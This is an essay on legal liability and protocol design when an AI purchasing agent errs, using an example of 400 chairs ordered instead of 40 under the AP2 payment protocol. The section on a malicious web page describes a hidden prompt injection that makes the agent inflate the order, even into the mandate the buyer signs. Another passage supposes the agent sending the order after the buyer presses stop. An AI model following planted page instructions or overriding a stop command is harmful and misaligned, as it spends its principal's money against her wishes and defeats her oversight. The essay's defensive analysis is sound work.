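| Closed version | The seller's own signed checkout, which would normally list products, quantities and prices | The payee, the amount, the payment method and a code linking the payment to the checkout |

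If the buyer is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. The buyer sees the final purchase there and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. This produces the closed mandates.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the mandates before completing the sale.

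If she is going to be absent, she approves open mandates beforehand. The agent later finds a cart that seems to fit and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The seller must then check the cart against her limits on products and quantities, while the payment companies check the amount. A seller who can't tell whether an order meets the limits can ask for her to approve it herself.

### What the signature proves

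A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the mandate since someone signed it with a particular key. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a mandate that passes the required checks can also serve as evidence of what the user saw. But the mandate doesn't show that she read what she saw. A careful approval of 400 chairs would produce the same mandate as a three-second one, because the format has no dedicated field for how long she looked.

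AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to hold the key and sign after she consents on the company's own screen. The signature is then the company's claim that she agreed. A seller may accept this, but it is weaker evidence if the firm and that company dispute what the screen showed.

Patel (2026) argues in *Contracting By Agent* that proving an account or device acted isn't the same as proving that its owner intended the specific transaction. An authorized payment also doesn't prove that she agreed to all the seller's terms, such as a fee for returning 360 chairs. Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the customer could have read them. Patel thinks this reasoning is weaker when only the agent went through the checkout. If he is right, the firm could be bound to buy the chairs and still have an argument against the return fee.

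The protocol leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others. Even if a card network reversed the $60,000 charge, the seller could sue for the price.

### The agent acts under a $10,000 cap

Under a standing mandate, the buyer sets a limit of $10,000 and doesn't look at individual orders. The outcome of the order for 400 chairs depends on where that limit is recorded. If it is in a signed Payment Mandate, the payment companies must reject a $60,000 charge. If it is only in the agent's settings, nothing outside the agent stops the order, and a seller who didn't know about the limit can probably hold the firm to the purchase. If the firm buys on invoice, there may also be no card payment to block.

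A cap on each payment also misses smaller errors and repeated orders. The agent could order 66 chairs for $9,900, or place ten separate orders for 40 chairs each and spend the full $60,000, without exceeding it. AP2 has a separate limit on total spending that addresses repeated orders, but it is easy to set wrongly. The documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, while its example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A firm that entered 1,000,000 for both, meaning $10,000, could end up with a budget of $1 million.

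A limit on quantity is better suited to catching this mistake. If the open Checkout Mandate specifies 40 chairs, an order for 400 fails the seller's check, as does an order for 39.

If the seller can see the $10,000 cap and accepts the order anyway, the firm would probably not be bound by it. Chopra and White would find no apparent authority, because the firm had told the seller the limit of the agent's authority. Under UNCITRAL's rule, the seller should have known that the firm didn't expect a $60,000 order, and the firm had good reason to think its cap would hold. A court that treated the agent purely as a tool could reach the same result through the law of mistake.

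In AP2, however, the seller doesn't normally see the cap. The cap is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the seller receives the limits on products and quantities. If only the seller's payment processor had seen the cap, a court would have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counted as the seller's.

A seller who sees no limit might still have reason to suspect a mistake. In *Quoine*, the price was 250 times the market rate, but $150 is a normal price for an office chair, and sellers like large orders. The firm would need other evidence, such as years of much smaller orders from the same seller or a delivery address that plainly couldn't hold 400 chairs. UNCITRAL's guide doesn't specify who must prove what the seller should have known, so that depends on each country's rules of evidence.

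### The agent acts alone while the buyer watches

In the last design, the agent orders by itself, and the buyer has a stop button and a feed that shows what the agent is doing. She can prevent the mistake if the feed shows the order two minutes before the agent sends it, but the button can't undo the contract if "400 chairs ordered" appears only after the seller has accepted.

As with the bakery's flour, if she lets the order go through, the firm is still bound by it and has a weaker claim against the agent's developer. The log would show what the feed displayed, but not whether she was at her desk.

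Suppose she presses the button in time and the agent sends the order anyway. She has withdrawn her instruction, but the seller doesn't know that, so the firm could still be bound by the order. Similarly, an employer can be bound by orders from a purchasing employee it dismissed without telling suppliers. With the log, the firm would have a strong claim against the developer.

If she tells the seller about the error before it ships anything, the seller may agree to cancel, and nobody can say the firm accepted the order by staying silent. If she knows about the 400 chairs and her colleagues start using them, a court could infer that the firm has adopted the purchase.

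| Design | Is the firm bound? | What did the buyer know? | What did the seller know? | What would prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dictates each step | Almost certainly | The number she said, and the number entered if it appeared on screen | An order for 400 chairs | A recording of her instructions |
| She approves a summary | Yes if it showed 400; probably even if it didn't | Whatever the summary showed, if she read it | An order for 400, perhaps with a signed approval | A signed mandate and a copy of the screen |
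| She sets a $10,000 cap | Probably, unless the seller could see the cap | The cap, but not the order | An order for 400, and any limits it received | The open mandate and proof of who received it |
| She watches a feed | Probably | The order, if she was looking | An order for 400 | The feed's log, including any use of the stop button |

### A malicious web page changes the order

So far the agent has made a mistake. Suppose instead that, while comparing prices, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to order ten times as many chairs, and follows it. If the seller planted the instruction, the seller knew that the firm didn't want 400 chairs and shouldn't be able to rely on the order. The seller would probably be liable for fraud too.

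The case is harder if the page belongs to an outsider who earns commission on the sale and the seller is innocent. The firm could rely on UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions only if the seller should have noticed something wrong, so the firm would probably have to pay and then look for the attacker or sue the developer. An American court might instead treat the order as a forgery, but none appears to have decided this.

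AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent such attacks and treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. If the buyer is present, the seller's signed checkout should still show the true quantity on the trusted surface, but that helps only if she reads it. If she is absent, her limits still apply, so AP2 describes the worst outcomes as "strictly bounded".

The protection has a gap, because the agent drafts the limits that the buyer signs. If the agent reads the malicious page before she signs, it could write 400 into the mandate. She could notice the change, but if she clicked without reading, the attacker's number would carry a valid signature that appears to be hers.

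### When the law wants the person's own judgment

Suppose the firm refuses to pay, and its agent drafts a court complaint alleging that the seller knew the order was a mistake. The firm's lawyer clicks "approve" after three seconds, and the agent files the complaint with her signature. The filing is legally hers, but she has probably broken the rules of court. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who signed AI-written briefs without reading them.

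A one-line summary can tell the buyer everything needed to approve a purchase. The lawyer's signature, however, certifies that she has made an inquiry, and reading a summary can't replace that inquiry. Supervising the agent more closely wouldn't replace it either. If she dictated every word of the complaint without checking whether the seller knew anything, she would still break the rule. She could properly approve the final draft much faster if she had spent the previous week examining the evidence.

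A decision about someone's benefits also depends on judgment. Suppose an agent recommends stopping a disabled man's housing benefit, and an official approves this in three seconds without opening the man's file. The decision is the benefits office's, and the man loses the money unless he challenges it. But under European data protection law, the decision would probably count as solely automated, because the official's part was only symbolic. This is an inference from the Amsterdam ruling on Uber's drivers, which concerned a private company. Even if the decision does count as solely automated, a national law might authorize it.

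A standing rule would help the official no more than the click does. Under the rule "Stop payments when reported income exceeds the limit," nobody considers whether this man reported his income correctly, though the rule may be sensible. With a stop button, the official could intervene, but she could also let every decision through without considering any.

The guiding principles for automated decisions listed in Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) separate attributing a decision from having a human review significant decisions, so a poor review needn't cast doubt on whose decision it was.

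Mathews and colleagues ask whether other acts, such as waiving legal rights, verifying someone's age or accepting an arbitration clause, should always involve a human. They expect legislators to require human confirmation for some kinds of consent. Their list also includes forming contracts, but American law already lets programs do that without human review. A general requirement of human approval would undo much of the electronic contracting that the statutes were meant to protect.

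### Design features that change the legal answer

**What the screen shows.** The screen should show the quantity and the total together, preferably beside the firm's usual order. A clear screen makes the mistake less likely, but it won't release the firm from its contract with the seller, and it weakens any claim against the developer. A misleading screen can shift the loss to whoever designed it. For a lawyer or a benefits official, the screen must also give access to the evidence behind the recommendation.

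A delay before the chair order goes out affects who is at fault more than whether the firm is bound. In the benefits case, the official's time and power to refuse can determine whether the decision legally counts as a human one at all.

**Limits that outsiders can see.** A spending cap protects the firm against the seller mainly if the seller is told about it. But firms may not want sellers to know their budgets, since a seller who learns that a customer can spend $10,000 has less reason to offer a discount. A limit of 40 chairs reveals less about the budget and catches the error more precisely.

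**Records.** Patel recommends logs that separately record what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented and what the agent accepted. For the chairs, those entries might be 40, 400, 400 and 400, which would show that the agent misinterpreted the buyer's instruction. He also advises saving the exact terms in force at the time of the sale. Such records can hurt the firm that keeps them, for example by proving that the buyer did ask for 400.

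If the firm could make only one of these changes, it should probably send the seller a signed limit of 40 chairs. A seller that followed the protocol would then reject the order for 400, so nobody would have to argue about what the buyer saw in three seconds.
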